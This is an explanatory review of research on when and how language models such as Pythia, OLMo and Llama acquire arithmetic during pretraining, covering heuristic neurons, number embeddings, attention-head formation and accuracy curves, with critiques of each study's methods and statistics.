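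The researchers conclude that the temporary heuristics gradually become vestigial. This partly answers the worry about replacement, because the neurons that last already contribute much of the model's arithmetic ability at earlier checkpoints.

The 79% figure is more impressive if fewer neurons are shared. If the shared neurons made up 79% of the heuristic neurons at a typical checkpoint, a random selection of the same size might do just as well, but if they made up 40%, the result would be strong evidence that the most useful heuristics are the ones that survive. The researchers compared their chosen neurons with random sets in the knockout experiments, but not in this one.

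The average also covers very different stages of training. Near the end of the run, nearly all the heuristic neurons are presumably shared with the finished model. An average of 79% would fit an even rise from 60% at the earliest checkpoint to 98% near the end. The early values matter most for deciding whether the model changed its method.

The temporary neurons may contribute more than the remaining 21%. Heuristics are redundant, so two separate groups of neurons could each produce most of the performance alone. To measure the temporary neurons' own contribution, the researchers would have to keep only those neurons and switch off the shared ones.

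Nikankin and colleagues suggest that models learn these heuristics early and reinforce them over time, and may come to rely too heavily on simple early strategies. The 79% figure supports the claim that many useful heuristics form early. It provides little information about reinforcement, because it is a ratio within each checkpoint and could stay the same even if every neuron's effect on the answer doubled.

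Some separate evidence suggests that simple strategies come first. *Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* reports that models learning to multiply long numbers start with shortcuts that need only a few of the input tokens, and add more complex patterns later. They quickly learn the first and last digits of the answer but struggle with the middle ones. The heuristics in Pythia-6.9B may form in a similar order, perhaps with those for broad ranges appearing before those for exact remainders. The published curve can't show whether they do, because it averages over all heuristic types.

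### Did the heuristics replace another method?

To look for a method competing with the heuristics, Nikankin and colleagues repeated their knockout experiment at every checkpoint. They used 50 problems per operation that the model answered correctly at that checkpoint. For each problem, they switched off 5, 10 or 25 neurons per layer whose heuristics applied to it. For comparison, they switched off a similar number of randomly chosen heuristic neurons.

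Switching off the matching neurons reduced accuracy much more than switching off random ones, at every checkpoint and for all three numbers of neurons tested. Switching off 25 matching neurons per layer, or up to 450 across the 18 middle and late layers studied in this model, reduced accuracy to nearly zero throughout training.

After losing the heuristics, the model at step 23,000 answered almost none of these problems. It should still have answered some if it had a second, independent way of doing arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues therefore conclude that the bag of heuristics emerged steadily, "rather than appearing abruptly or replacing other mechanisms". On their project page, they say more cautiously that the results make another algorithm-based mechanism "unlikely".

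The cautious version fits the evidence better because of how the neurons are labelled. Neurons that promote answers directly are selected for raising the logit of the correct answer. Any method that finishes in the MLP layers has to raise that logit through some set of neurons, and will fail without them. This applies to a store of memorized sums and to the Clock algorithm, which Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed for this same model. The knockouts are good evidence against a method that bypasses the heuristic neurons, but weaker evidence that the calculation feeding those neurons stayed the same from step 23,000 to step 143,000.

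The knockout experiment also covers only problems that the model already gets right. Accuracy before each knockout is therefore always 100%, so the experiment can't show the model improving. The problems may also differ between checkpoints, with easier ones making up more of the sample early on. The experiment would miss a new method that was still producing wrong answers.

This restriction matters a lot for Pythia-6.9B, which gets most problems wrong even at the end of training. The accuracies below come from Nikankin and colleagues, and the counts follow from their rules for choosing problems. For Pythia, those rules limit answers to about 520, the largest number it represents as a single token.

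| Operation | Final accuracy | Problems allowed (approx.) | Answered correctly (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 30% | 87,000 | 26,000 |
| Subtraction | 4% | 45,000 | 1,800 |
| Multiplication | 27% | 3,500 | 950 |
| Division | 75% | 90,000 | 68,000 |

Pythia's division score, its highest for any operation, is misleading because most of the problems can be answered without dividing. The researchers ignore remainders, so 45 ÷ 4 counts as 11, and the answer is 0 whenever the first number is smaller than the second. This is true of half the problems, so a model that always answered 0 would score 50%. In another quarter, the first number is at least as large as the second but less than twice as large, so the answer is 1. A model that could only recognize these two cases would score 75%. If Pythia gets all the zero-answer problems right, they make up two-thirds of its correct divisions,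 and probably a similar share of the division problems in the knockout experiment.

Multiplication has a similar weakness. The limit on answer size excludes most products, and about a third of the remaining problems multiply by 0 or 1. Solving those easy cases alone would be enough to score 27%, although the published accuracies don't show which problems the model gets right. For subtraction, any conclusion about the mechanism rests on the 4% of problems that the model can do.

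Addition is the best test of the four operations because the model gets tens of thousands of additions right, and fewer than 1% of the allowed problems involve adding 0. The correct answers may still over-represent numbers that are common in the training text, since the Pythia team found that frequency affects performance. The evidence that heuristics didn't replace an earlier method is therefore reasonably good for the additions that Pythia can do after step 23,000, but much weaker for the other operations.

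### What happened before step 23,000?

The analysis begins after 48 billion tokens, when the model was already good at arithmetic, though Nikankin and colleagues don't say what accuracy they count as good. Before then, the ability could have developed slowly or within a few hundred steps, and the model could have temporarily used a different method.

Researchers could investigate this with Pythia's earlier checkpoints. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* uses the same 13 checkpoints from step 23,000 onward, plus 14 earlier ones from step 0 to step 13,000.

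Some of the experiments are harder to run on earlier checkpoints because the model's accuracy is low. The knockouts and the patching that identifies the important neurons both require correct answers. Labelling a neuron doesn't require them, because the rule uses the neuron's activations and its effect on the logits across all problems. Researchers could therefore take the neurons that matter in the finished model and look for their patterns at step 5,000, when the model may be getting nearly every sum wrong. If most of the patterns were already there, the heuristics would have formed well before the ability showed up in the model's accuracy.

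Other parts of a model can form very early. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) examined the attention heads that let a model continue a repeated sequence, in three models with about 1 billion parameters each. Two-thirds of the heads in the final circuit were identifiable after 0.3% to 2% of training. In Pythia, 2% of training is step 2,860. The arithmetic circuit also needs attention heads, to copy the operands to the "=" sign. If those heads form on a similar schedule, they would be in place long before step 23,000, and the MLP neurons that use what they copy would develop more slowly.

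Later in training, the gaps between checkpoints could also hide rapid changes. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) reports that attention heads' score for attending to the previous token rose from 0.37 at step 512 to 0.95 at step 1,000 in both models studied. A 10,000-step gap between checkpoints is about 20 times as long. If a large group of heuristic neurons formed just as quickly at step 50,000, the curve would show only that the share was higher at step 53,000 than at step 43,000.

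Nikankin and colleagues used about one in nine of the 121 Pythia checkpoints between steps 23,000 and 143,000. A finer series is practical, at least for smaller models and measurements that need less compute. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) evaluates 123 Pythia checkpoints at intervals of 1,000 steps.

Researchers can find when an ability first appears without testing every checkpoint. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes a search for the first Pythia checkpoint at which a model answers a particular prompt correctly. The search tests the middle checkpoint, then moves to the earlier half if the answer is right or the later half if it is wrong, and repeats. Eight tests are enough to search all 154 checkpoints.

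This search works only if the model keeps giving the right answer once it has found it, which the researchers confirmed for their own tasks. That may not hold for sums. When the correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer have almost equal logits, small changes in the weights could make the model switch between them several times. But if the model kept the right answer for most sums, the search would find the training step at which it first got each one right. If these steps fell within a few thousand of each other, they would point to a sudden onset, while a spread from step 5,000 to step 100,000 would point to a gradual one.

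### Has anyone repeated the analysis?

No one seems to have published a replication of the heuristic-neuron analysis across checkpoints, on Pythia-6.9B or any other model. This is partly because few researchers study how mechanisms develop. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, most interpretability research treats a trained model as static. The closest follow-up on heuristic neurons, *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, also does this and compares different ways of writing a problem.

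The closest work on another model's checkpoints is *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* by Li and Subramani (2026). They followed the circuits for six tasks, including addition, through the pretraining of OLMo 2 1B. For each problem, they found the components that mattered most for the answer. They then calculated how many of these also mattered for at least half of the problems in the same task, a measure they call reuse.

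Reuse was highest within the first 32 billion tokens and declined over the rest of pretraining. The Pythia analysis begins at 48 billion tokens, so a study of OLMo with the same starting point would have missed this peak. But it isn't clear how the peak relates to arithmetic. The model's accuracy was around chance for most of training, and a component can matter for many prompts because it handles something they all share, such as their format. Li and Subramani also didn't sort neurons into heuristics, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the Pythia findings.

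In their experiments on five finished models, typically only about 4% of the important neurons for one problem were also important for at least half of the problems in the same task. A bag of heuristics would produce roughly this result, since different sums use different neurons. A replication would need care because a list of the most important neurons could depend heavily on which problems the researchers sampled.

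The method used to find the neurons also matters. Li and Subramani compared the neurons selected by two methods that estimate the effect of activation patching. They measured overlap as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either set, so identical sets would score 1. The overlap was only 0.32 to 0.43 for addition and lower for the other tasks. If the methods disagree this much about a single finished model, a team that changed both the method and the model couldn't tell which change caused a different result.

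Li and Subramani repeated their analysis in Google's Gemma 2 2B, replacing neurons with features, which are units that a separate network extracts from the model's activity. Reuse for addition was 41% with features, compared with 4% with neurons. A feature that many sums share may be easier to follow between checkpoints than thousands of neurons that each help with a few.

*Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* (2026) instead measures how well classifiers at four layers of a model can identify the correct digit at successive checkpoints. This tracks how clearly the model represents the answer, but doesn't show which neurons produce it.

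The simplest replication would use Pythia's second 6.9-billion-parameter model, which EleutherAI trained on a version of the Pile with near-duplicates removed. It has the same checkpoint schedule, so any difference in the curves would come from the training data or from chance. A test on OLMo would show whether the pattern extends beyond Pythia. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026), which studied a different question, repeated a Pythia experiment on 44 checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B. It aligned the models by tokens processed rather than by training steps.

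## When do number representations and numerical circuits form?

A neuron can respond to even-numbered results only if the model represents numbers in a suitable form and attention heads bring both operands together. Researchers have tracked number representations and several kinds of attention head starting long before step 23,000, where the analysis of heuristic neurons begins. Most of this work used other models and tasks other than sums.

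### When is a remainder readable?

A model stores a fixed list of values, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary and looks it up before any layer processes the text. Fu and colleagues trained models with about 300 million parameters on roughly 10 billion tokens of educational web pages. They then examined the embeddings of the numbers from 0 to 999, each of which was a single token, to see whether they reflect remainders, such as whether a number is even (its remainder when divided by 2) or what its last digit is (its remainder when divided by 10).

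One of their measures is Fourier power, which shows how strongly the embeddings rise and fall in a wave that repeats every *T* numbers. If *E*(*n*) is the embedding of the number *n*, then

power at period *T* = | Σ *E*(*n*) × (cos(2π*n*/*T*) − *i* sin(2π*n*/*T*)) |² / 1,000

where the sum covers all thousand numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. For *T* = 2, the wave just alternates between +1 and −1. The sum is then the total of the even numbers' embeddings minus the total of the odd numbers' embeddings, and the power is high if the two totals are far apart. A spike is a period at which the power is much higher than at neighboring periods.

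Their other measure is the score of a linear probe that predicts *n* mod *T*, the remainder when *n* is divided by *T*. They trained each probe on 90% of the numbers and tested it on the rest, so it couldn't succeed by memorizing. Because guessing is right more often for small *T*, they adjusted the accuracy:

score = 100 × (accuracy − 1/*T*) / (1 − 1/*T*)

A probe with chance accuracy scores 0 and a perfect probe scores 100. For the last digit, a score of 85.4 means about 87% accuracy.

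A spike at period 10 doesn't guarantee that a probe can read a number's last digit. The proof averages the embeddings of all numbers ending in 0, then of all numbers ending in 1, and so on. The total power of the waves that complete a whole number of cycles every 10 numbers depends only on how far apart these ten averages are. If the averages are all the same, the power is zero, and the logistic regression probe used in the paper has nothing to learn from. Some power at these periods is therefore necessary. But the probe has to classify individual numbers, and their embeddings may be scattered so widely around the averages that the ten groups overlap.

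The proof includes an example in which each embedding is a single position on a line:

position = 5 × (last digit) + *B* × (the number without its last digit)

If *B* is 0.03, 47 is at 35.12, 57 is at 35.15 and 997 is at 37.97, while 48 is at 40.12. The thousand numbers form ten groups, one for each last digit, and nine cuts separate them perfectly. If *B* is 50, 47 is at 235, 48 is at 240 and 57 is at 285. The numbers are then in counting order, so the last digits run from 0 to 9 a hundred times. A linear probe can divide the line into at most ten stretches, and any long stretch contains every last digit about equally often, so the probe's accuracy can be at most 10.9%, compared with 10% for guessing.

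The power at period 10 is the same in both cases because the value of *B* shifts the average position for each of the ten last digits by the same amount. For example, the average position of numbers ending in 8 is always 5 higher than that of numbers ending in 7.

This happens in real networks too. Fu and colleagues trained an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary, on the same data. It had more power at period 10 than their Transformer, the type of network used in Pythia, OLMo and Llama. But the LSTM's probe scores were at chance for every remainder, and reducing it from 12 layers to 4 made no difference. When they added connections that let each layer add to its input instead of replacing it, the score rose to 85 for even versus odd and 39 for the last digit.

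Even a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text has spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10, presumably because people write round numbers more often. Researchers who look only for spikes could therefore conclude that a model has learned remainders when it has learned little more than which numbers are common.

### Do readable remainders appear suddenly?

In the Transformer, Fourier power and probe scores both rose smoothly from the start of training for *T* = 2, 5 and 10. Fu and colleagues attribute this gradual rise to the variety of ordinary text, where numbers keep appearing in new contexts and there is no fixed set of examples to memorize.

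The whole run used about 9.4 billion tokens, which Pythia would process in about 4,500 steps, less than a fifth of the way to step 23,000. If Pythia-6.9B developed similarly, the remainders of its operands were readable long before the earliest checkpoint that anyone has searched for heuristic neurons. But the two models differ in size, data and batch size, so the comparison is rough.

The smooth curve rules out all the embeddings becoming readable at once. But the probe score averages over a thousand numbers, so individual numbers could still have become readable abruptly, at different times.

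By the end of training, some remainders were much easier to read than others. The score was 96.1 for *T* = 2, 85.4 for *T* = 10, 63.5 for *T* = 5 and 34.9 for *T* = 4. It was close to chance for *T* = 3, 7 and 9, which share no factor with 10.

Remainders after division by 5 are harder for a linear probe to read than last digits, even though the last digit determines the remainder. The probe for *T* = 5 has to put numbers ending in 3 and numbers ending in 8 in the same group, and it may be unable to do so if their embeddings are far apart with other groups between them. A low score therefore doesn't mean that the information is missing, and later layers, which aren't limited to linear operations, may still be able to recover it.

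Remainders are easier to read from larger fully trained models. All eight models that Fu and colleagues tested, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion, scored above 98 for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. Llama-3-8B also scored 99.8 for division by 3, but was at chance for 7. DeepSeek-V3 scored 84.4 for 7 and 92.0 for 9. These are all final checkpoints, so they don't show whether the harder remainders emerge late in the training of a single model.

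### What in ordinary text teaches a model remainders?

Fu and colleagues trained the same Transformer on altered versions of the data, or limited the text it could process at once. The spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 stayed almost the same under all these conditions, but the probe scores for the last digit changed more.

| Change | Last-digit score |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers can influence one another | 77.2 |
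| The model sees 64 tokens at a time instead of 1,024 | 72.0 |
| No number can influence another | 45.0 |
| The model sees two tokens at a time | 40.6 |
| Numbers are swapped between texts | 28.8 |
| Each number is resampled at random | Chance |

In the swapped version, the words stayed in place but the numbers came from other documents, in their original order. For example, "a 24-hour clock" might become "a 350-hour clock". The model could still learn which numbers tend to follow each other, but not which words they go with. In the resampled version, each number was drawn independently at random, based only on how often it appeared overall, so the model could learn nothing from the words or neighboring numbers.

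Preventing numbers from influencing one another is the most informative change for arithmetic, because a model that never processes two numbers together can't learn from sums like 15 + 93 = 108. The model trained this way still scored 45.0, which means the probe got about half of the last digits right. So a model can learn a good deal about remainders from the words around single numbers, without any arithmetic.

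This helps explain why the rise is smooth. Worked sums are probably a small part of the training text, but any sentence with a number can improve that number's embedding a little.

Fu and colleagues then tested whether better embeddings help with arithmetic. Their models were too small and too lightly trained for a useful test of general mathematics, so the team trained two of them further on addition with 6-digit and 9-digit numbers. The model first trained on the original text improved much faster than the one first trained on resampled numbers.

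This fits the idea that readable remainders make addition easier to learn. But resampling removed everything a model could learn about numbers from the text, including which ones are large and which are small, so the experiment can't show that remainders made the difference. Models that Fu and colleagues trained only on long additions also developed readable remainders, so these can form without ordinary text.

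### Do accurate models need waves?

Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, tried to recover the exact number, rather than a remainder, from its embedding. Their best probe was designed on the assumption that embeddings follow a wave pattern. It identified numbers left out of its training with nearly perfect accuracy in almost every Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 model they tested.

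The exception was OLMo 2 32B, whose embeddings showed little of the pattern, although it is very good at arithmetic.

| Model | Wrong additions | Wrong subtractions |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 22.21% | 28.08% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.12% | 0.36% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.21% | 0.17% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.05% | 0.37% |

Accurate arithmetic therefore doesn't require embeddings that follow this pattern. OLMo 2 1B has the pattern but gets more than a fifth of additions wrong, so the pattern doesn't guarantee accuracy either. However, these probes examined only the embeddings, so OLMo 2 32B could still form waves in its later layers, where other models use the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark described.

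The pattern seems to matter at least a little in models that have it. The probe misread four numbers in the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model: 0, 4, 977 and 999. Kadlčík and colleagues adjusted the embeddings of these four to fit the pattern, and the error rate on additions involving them fell from 17.6% to 13.0%. Most of the errors remained, so they must have had other causes.

Models may commonly learn arithmetic through a smooth growth of waves, as one small Transformer did, but this is probably not the only way. Nobody seems to have tracked OLMo 2 32B's embeddings through training to see what developed instead of waves.

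### A circuit that compares years

Attention heads change more during training. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* tracked Pythia models on a numerical task throughout training. The models had to continue sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any ending from 33 to 99 makes sense. The score was the probability the model gave to those endings minus the probability it gave to endings from 00 to 32. A model that gave 80% to valid endings and 10% to invalid ones would score 0.7.

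This "greater-than" task is much easier than a sum. Many endings are correct, and a model's score rises when it shifts some of its probability toward later years, even if it represents the number's size only roughly. A model that spread its probability evenly over all hundred endings would score 0.34 on the example.

Two kinds of attention head support the task. An induction head continues repeated sequences. If "Mary Smith" appeared earlier and "Mary" appears again, the head attends to the earlier "Smith" and makes "Smith" more likely to come next. A successor head detects an item in an ordered series, such as "Thursday" or "11", and makes the item that follows it in the series more likely.

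In most of the models, induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion tokens, or about step 1,000. The ability to compare years emerged immediately afterward, and successor heads developed at about the same time. Every model with 160 million to 12 billion parameters learned to compare years at roughly the same rate. By contrast, Pythia models with fewer than 1 billion parameters are poor at arithmetic even late in training.

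Pythia has only three checkpoints between 1 and 5 billion tokens, at steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000, so the order of events in this period is hard to establish. The team also tracked only attention heads. They left out the MLP neurons that the greater-than task also depends on, because they considered the neurons' general behavior too poorly understood to follow. These neurons are the part of the circuit most comparable to the bag of heuristics, and how they develop during training is still unknown.

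The heads kept changing after the models had learned the task. In the 160-million-parameter model, the main successor head was in layer 5 for most of training, but a head in layer 11 took over that role toward the end. The total strength of successor heads in the circuits also declined, but performance did not.

The evidence that the algorithm survives such changes comes from the circuit for sentences about Mary and John, in which each stage continued to depend strongly on the one before it. The same may be true of the circuit for comparing years, but the team didn't test it and cautioned that more complex tasks might allow a wider range of algorithms.

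### How sharply do attention heads form?

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* examines individual heads more closely. It tested them on sequences of random tokens in which a pair such as A B appeared once and A appeared again later without B. When processing the second A, an induction head should attend to B. The score compares the head's attention to B with the attention B would get if the head attended to every position equally.

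The strongest induction head in the finished Pythia 1B scored 4 at 1.1 billion tokens and 172 at 6.3 billion. Its score then stayed between about 148 and 182, so nearly all of the rise happened within 2% of the run. The rise may have been much faster, because in a separate set of measurements the best head in the model already scored 125 at step 1,000, or 2.1 billion tokens.

Pythia 1B had at least three strong induction heads by 6 billion training tokens, OLMoE (a model that uses only some of its weights for each token) by 20 billion, and OLMo 1B by 23 billion. The heads may have formed earlier. For OLMoE, 20 billion tokens is the earliest published checkpoint.

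Induction heads also don't form after a fixed number of tokens. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025), models with smaller batches or shorter contexts formed them after fewer tokens, though after more steps. All the Pythia models use the same batch size and context length, which may partly explain why their induction heads emerge together.

The sharpest jump in the three-model study involved attention sinks, which are heads that attend mainly to the first token of the text, whatever that token is. In OLMo 1B, they rose from 7.4% to 70.3% of all heads between two neighboring checkpoints. The study calls this a sharp phase transition and describes the growth of sinks in the other two models as gradual. But the two OLMo checkpoints are 147 billion tokens apart, about half of Pythia's entire training.

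| Model | Share of sinks at start of period | Share at end of period | Average rise per billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 10.9% at 6 billion tokens | 46.1% at 80 billion | 0.48 points |
| OLMoE | 3.5% at 20 billion | 42.2% at 104 billion | 0.46 points |
| OLMo 1B | 7.4% at 117 billion | 70.3% at 264 billion | 0.43 points |

Sinks spread no faster per token in OLMo 1B than in the other two models. The jump looks sharper in OLMo because the study spaced its checkpoints by ratio, so OLMo's late growth fell into a single interval. The number of tokens slightly more than doubled in that interval, compared with a fivefold increase for OLMoE and a thirteenfold increase for Pythia. A claim that one model changed suddenly and another gradually therefore depends on the choice to count in tokens or in ratios.

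Induction heads form early, but many don't last. Of the heads in each model that passed the test when the circuit first formed or at the end, only about a third passed both times. The scores of OLMoE's two strongest early heads fell from 165 to 3 and from 156 to 1.

At the end of training, switching off one of these heads still lowered accuracy on repeated sequences by 3.1 percentage points, because its role in the circuit had changed to finding earlier occurrences of the current token. A heuristic neuron could similarly lose its label during training and still help with sums, so a count of labelled neurons may miss some that contribute.

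### Correct within 32 tries

Once the basic parts are in place, a model may still take a long time to give correct answers reliably. *Ghost Heads Across Training* (2026) followed OLMo-3-7B through pretraining and later training stages, testing it on arithmetic and two sets of mathematical problems. For each problem, the researchers sampled answers instead of always taking the most probable one. Pass@1 is the chance that a single sampled answer is correct, and pass@32 is the chance that at least one of 32 is.

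Pass@32 reached its ceiling during pretraining, while pass@1 was still far behind. Part of this gap is simple probability. If the model gives the correct answer with probability *p* on each try, then

pass@32 = 1 − (1 − *p*)³²

With *p* at 10%, pass@32 is already 97%. It can hardly rise any further, even though nine answers in ten are wrong.

The bag of heuristics would produce this kind of gap. Suppose a model solving "226 - 68 =" acquires the four heuristics from the earlier example one at a time, and outputs a random number from those that fit the heuristics it has so far.

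| Heuristics acquired so far | Numbers that fit | Pass@1 | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result is between 150 and 180 | 31 | 3% | 65% |
| Result is also even | 16 | 6% | 87% |
| Result also leaves remainder 3 when divided by 5 | 3 | 33% | Over 99.9% |
| Result also has 5 in the tens place | 1 | 100% | 100% |

In this simplified model, one rough estimate of size is enough to find the answer within 32 tries about two-thirds of the time. A high pass@32 during pretraining therefore shows only that the language model has narrowed down the answer, not that it can subtract. The gap also doesn't prove that OLMo-3-7B uses heuristics, because a model with an exact but unreliable procedure could have the same gap.

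The researchers used activation patching to look for the components that close the gap. They measured each component's effect on the model's top answer and on the probabilities of all the answers. The two measures usually agreed, but some attention heads, which the researchers call "ghost heads", had a large effect on the top answer and almost none on the probabilities.

Ghost heads could arise when two answers are almost tied. If the correct answer has a probability of 49% and a wrong one has 51%, moving only two percentage points from the wrong answer to the correct one changes the model's top answer. Such near-ties should be common during the period when the correct answer is often among a model's likely answers but not yet its top one.

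The ghost heads peaked when the training objective changed and faded within each phase. During mid-training (the annealing stage), the important effects became concentrated in a few heads on which both measures agreed. This suggests that the circuit was still changing long after the model could answer correctly, but the switch to new data at this stage may have caused the concentration.

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, later raised pass@1 without raising pass@32. It made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce. The researchers found that it shifted the whole model slightly and didn't reorganize particular circuits. They report the same pattern in three model families.

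### Why does arithmetic lag behind?

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) found a similar delay in a task without sums. It tested OLMo 2 models on prompts where some labels appeared twice and on prompts where each label appeared only once. The models could copy a repeated label at the earliest checkpoints tested. When each label appeared only once, the 7-billion-parameter model learned to choose the right one later, at some point before 630 billion tokens, and the 1-billion-parameter model never learned to do so.

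Together, these studies suggest a rough order, but they cover different models, and most of the figures are only the first checkpoint a study examined.

| Component or ability | Model | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads, then comparing years | Pythia, several sizes | Soon after 2 billion |
| Readable remainders | 300-million-parameter Transformer | Rising smoothly up to 9.4 billion |
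| Copying a repeated label | OLMo 2 1B and 7B | By 21 billion and 42 billion |
| Good performance on some sums | Pythia-6.9B | By 48 billion |
| Choosing a label that appeared once | OLMo 2 7B | By 630 billion |
| Reliable answers on the first try | OLMo-3-7B | Still lagging during pretraining |

In Pythia, good arithmetic appears up to 46 billion tokens after induction heads form, and even the fully trained Pythia-6.9B gets most additions wrong.

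One likely reason for the delay is that arithmetic components are useful less often than induction heads. Almost every document repeats names and phrases, so an induction head improves predictions throughout the training set as soon as it forms. A neuron for results between 150 and 180 helps predict far fewer tokens. The Pythia circuit study makes a related argument for why models of different sizes learn its tasks at similar times. If models learn the most frequently useful skills first, and all train on the same text, they should acquire those skills at about the same point.

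Another reason is that arithmetic needs more parts working together. A single induction head can copy any token, but a sum needs readable operands, heads that bring them together and enough neurons to make one answer more likely than all the others. These parts may form at different times. The general-purpose heads in these studies aren't necessarily the ones that copy operands, and researchers haven't yet directly measured when the operand-copying heads form.

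Some of the delay may also come from scoring. Induction heads and models that compare years get credit for a partial preference, but a model that is close to solving a sum usually gets none. Measuring the probability of the correct answer to each sum during Pythia's first 23,000 steps might show that arithmetic begins much earlier than the accuracy scores suggest.

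## Does accuracy on arithmetic rise smoothly or jump during pretraining?

The simplest way to track arithmetic ability during training is to give each checkpoint the same problems and count the right answers. Studies that do this have reported one "phase change", one steep jump, and a set of skills that appear roughly in the order schools teach them. Whether any of these results shows a sudden gain in ability depends on how many problems each score is based on, how far apart the checkpoints are, and whether the training data changed between them.

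### What changed after step 65,000?

Razeghi and colleagues reported in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Numerical Reasoning* (2022) that models tend to be more accurate on numbers that are common in their training text. The public models of the time had too few checkpoints to show when in training this effect begins. Biderman and colleagues tested the Pythia models on addition and multiplication to find out.

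The prompts had the form "Q: What is 37 plus 12? A:", and some included worked examples. The first number ranged from 0 to 99 and the second from 1 to 50, which gives 5,000 problems per operation. At each checkpoint, the team averaged accuracy over the 50 problems that share a first number, then compared this average with how often that number had appeared in the text the model had processed so far.

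"Pythia: A Suite for Analyzing Large Language Models Across Training and Scaling" describes a "significant phase change" after step 65,000, about 45% of the way through training. From then on, accuracy in the models with 2.8 billion parameters or more correlated with how often task-relevant terms appeared in the pretraining data. The correlation was absent at earlier checkpoints and largely absent in smaller models.

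The abrupt change is in a correlation, and Biderman and colleagues don't claim that accuracy itself jumped. Word counts are unlikely to have caused the change, because if the text is well shuffled, a number that is ten times as common as another early in training stays about ten times as common later. Repeated data can't have caused it either. The team used the models trained on the deduplicated Pile, which has 207 billion tokens, so these models started their second pass through it only at about step 99,000.

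A correlation between accuracy and how common the numbers are can seem to appear suddenly while accuracy grows steadily, because a model that gets nearly everything wrong scores close to zero on common and rare numbers alike. In this invented example, accuracy doubles every 20,000 steps and is always four times as high for common numbers as for rare ones, so the gap in percentage points also doubles every 20,000 steps.

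| Training step | Accuracy, common numbers | Accuracy, rare numbers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 1% | 0.25% | 0.75 points |
| 45,000 | 2% | 0.5% | 1.5 points |
| 65,000 | 4% | 1% | 3 points |
| 85,000 | 8% | 2% | 6 points |
| 105,000 | 16% | 4% | 12 points |
| 125,000 | 32% | 8% | 24 points |

Nothing special happens at step 65,000, but the gap is hard to see before it and obvious afterward. Noise makes the early gap even harder to see. If a model's true accuracy is *p*, its score on *n* problems will usually fall within this distance of *p*:

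margin of error = 2 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With *p* at 4% and *n* at 50, the margin is 5.5 percentage points, which is larger than the gap between common and rare numbers at that step.

For multiplication, Biderman and colleagues also compared accuracy on the most common tenth of the numbers with accuracy on the rarest tenth, and found that the gap widened during training. The widening fits gradual growth at least as well as a single change.

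Some arithmetic ability also seems to appear before the phase change. Pythia-6.9B already did well on some sums at step 23,000, where Nikankin and colleagues began their study of its heuristic neurons, although they used different prompts and a model trained on the original Pile.

The correlation is more useful as evidence about what the larger models were learning. If a model had found a general procedure for multiplying, its accuracy should depend less and less on how often it had encountered the number 37. The widening gap suggests that these models instead improved most on the numbers they had encountered most. However, small numbers are usually both more common and easier to multiply, so some of the apparent effect of frequency may come from the size of the numbers.

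### Do skills appear in school order?

Average accuracy across all arithmetic problems hides differences between skills. *MathCAMPS* (Mishra, Poesia and colleagues, 2024) tests each skill separately. Its 4,900 problems cover 44 skills from kindergarten to eighth grade, or about 111 problems per skill. The skills come from the Common Core, the curriculum standards that 41 US states have adopted.

For each skill, a program generates a problem in symbols and calculates the answer. OpenAI's GPT-4 then writes the problem in words and, without access to the original, translates its own text back into symbols. If the two versions have different answers, the program discards the problem. Mishra and colleagues checked 215 problems that passed this test, and 210 matched their official answers, so faulty problems should have little effect on the scores.

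The test used checkpoints of Pythia 12B, with one worked example in each prompt. Only seven of the 44 skills reached 30% accuracy by the end of training.

| Point in training | What Pythia 12B did best or began to do well |
|---|---|
| Step 28,000 | Adding and subtracting within 5 (kindergarten) |
| Step 57,000 | The same skill, now at 37%, and word problems with totals up to 20 (first grade) |
| Around the middle of the run | Evaluating powers, such as squares and cubes (sixth grade) |

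The researchers later tested checkpoints of OLMo, with two worked examples in each prompt. According to Ai2's *Watching an LLM learn math skills* (2025), many skills appeared in an order that correlates with the school curriculum, with simple arithmetic before algebra, even though most of the training text is in no particular order.

Skills that appear at different times could each improve gradually or suddenly. Ai2 writes that many abilities "don't appear all at once", but this describes the gaps between skills rather than how sharply each one improves.

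The Pythia measurements are also too coarse to show whether accuracy rises smoothly or jumps. Steps 28,000 and 57,000 are 61 billion tokens apart, almost three times the interval in the heuristic-neuron study, so a skill could improve suddenly anywhere between them. With about 111 problems per skill, a score of 37% has a margin of error of 9 points, so a moderate rise or dip from one checkpoint to the next could be noise.

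Some of the improvement may have little to do with arithmetic. Mishra and colleagues noticed that early checkpoints often repeated the question word for word, but by step 57,000 the model often produced a response. A model that repeats the question scores zero however well it can add. Part of the rise between these checkpoints could therefore come from learning to answer questions, which would raise scores on every skill at about the same time.

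Guessing is also easier for the first skills. Problems within 5 have only six possible answers, from 0 to 5, so a model that guesses in this range could get around one in six right without adding anything. An accuracy of 37% is modest by comparison. Harder problems have a wider range of possible answers, so a guess will almost never be right, and the skill will seem to start later.

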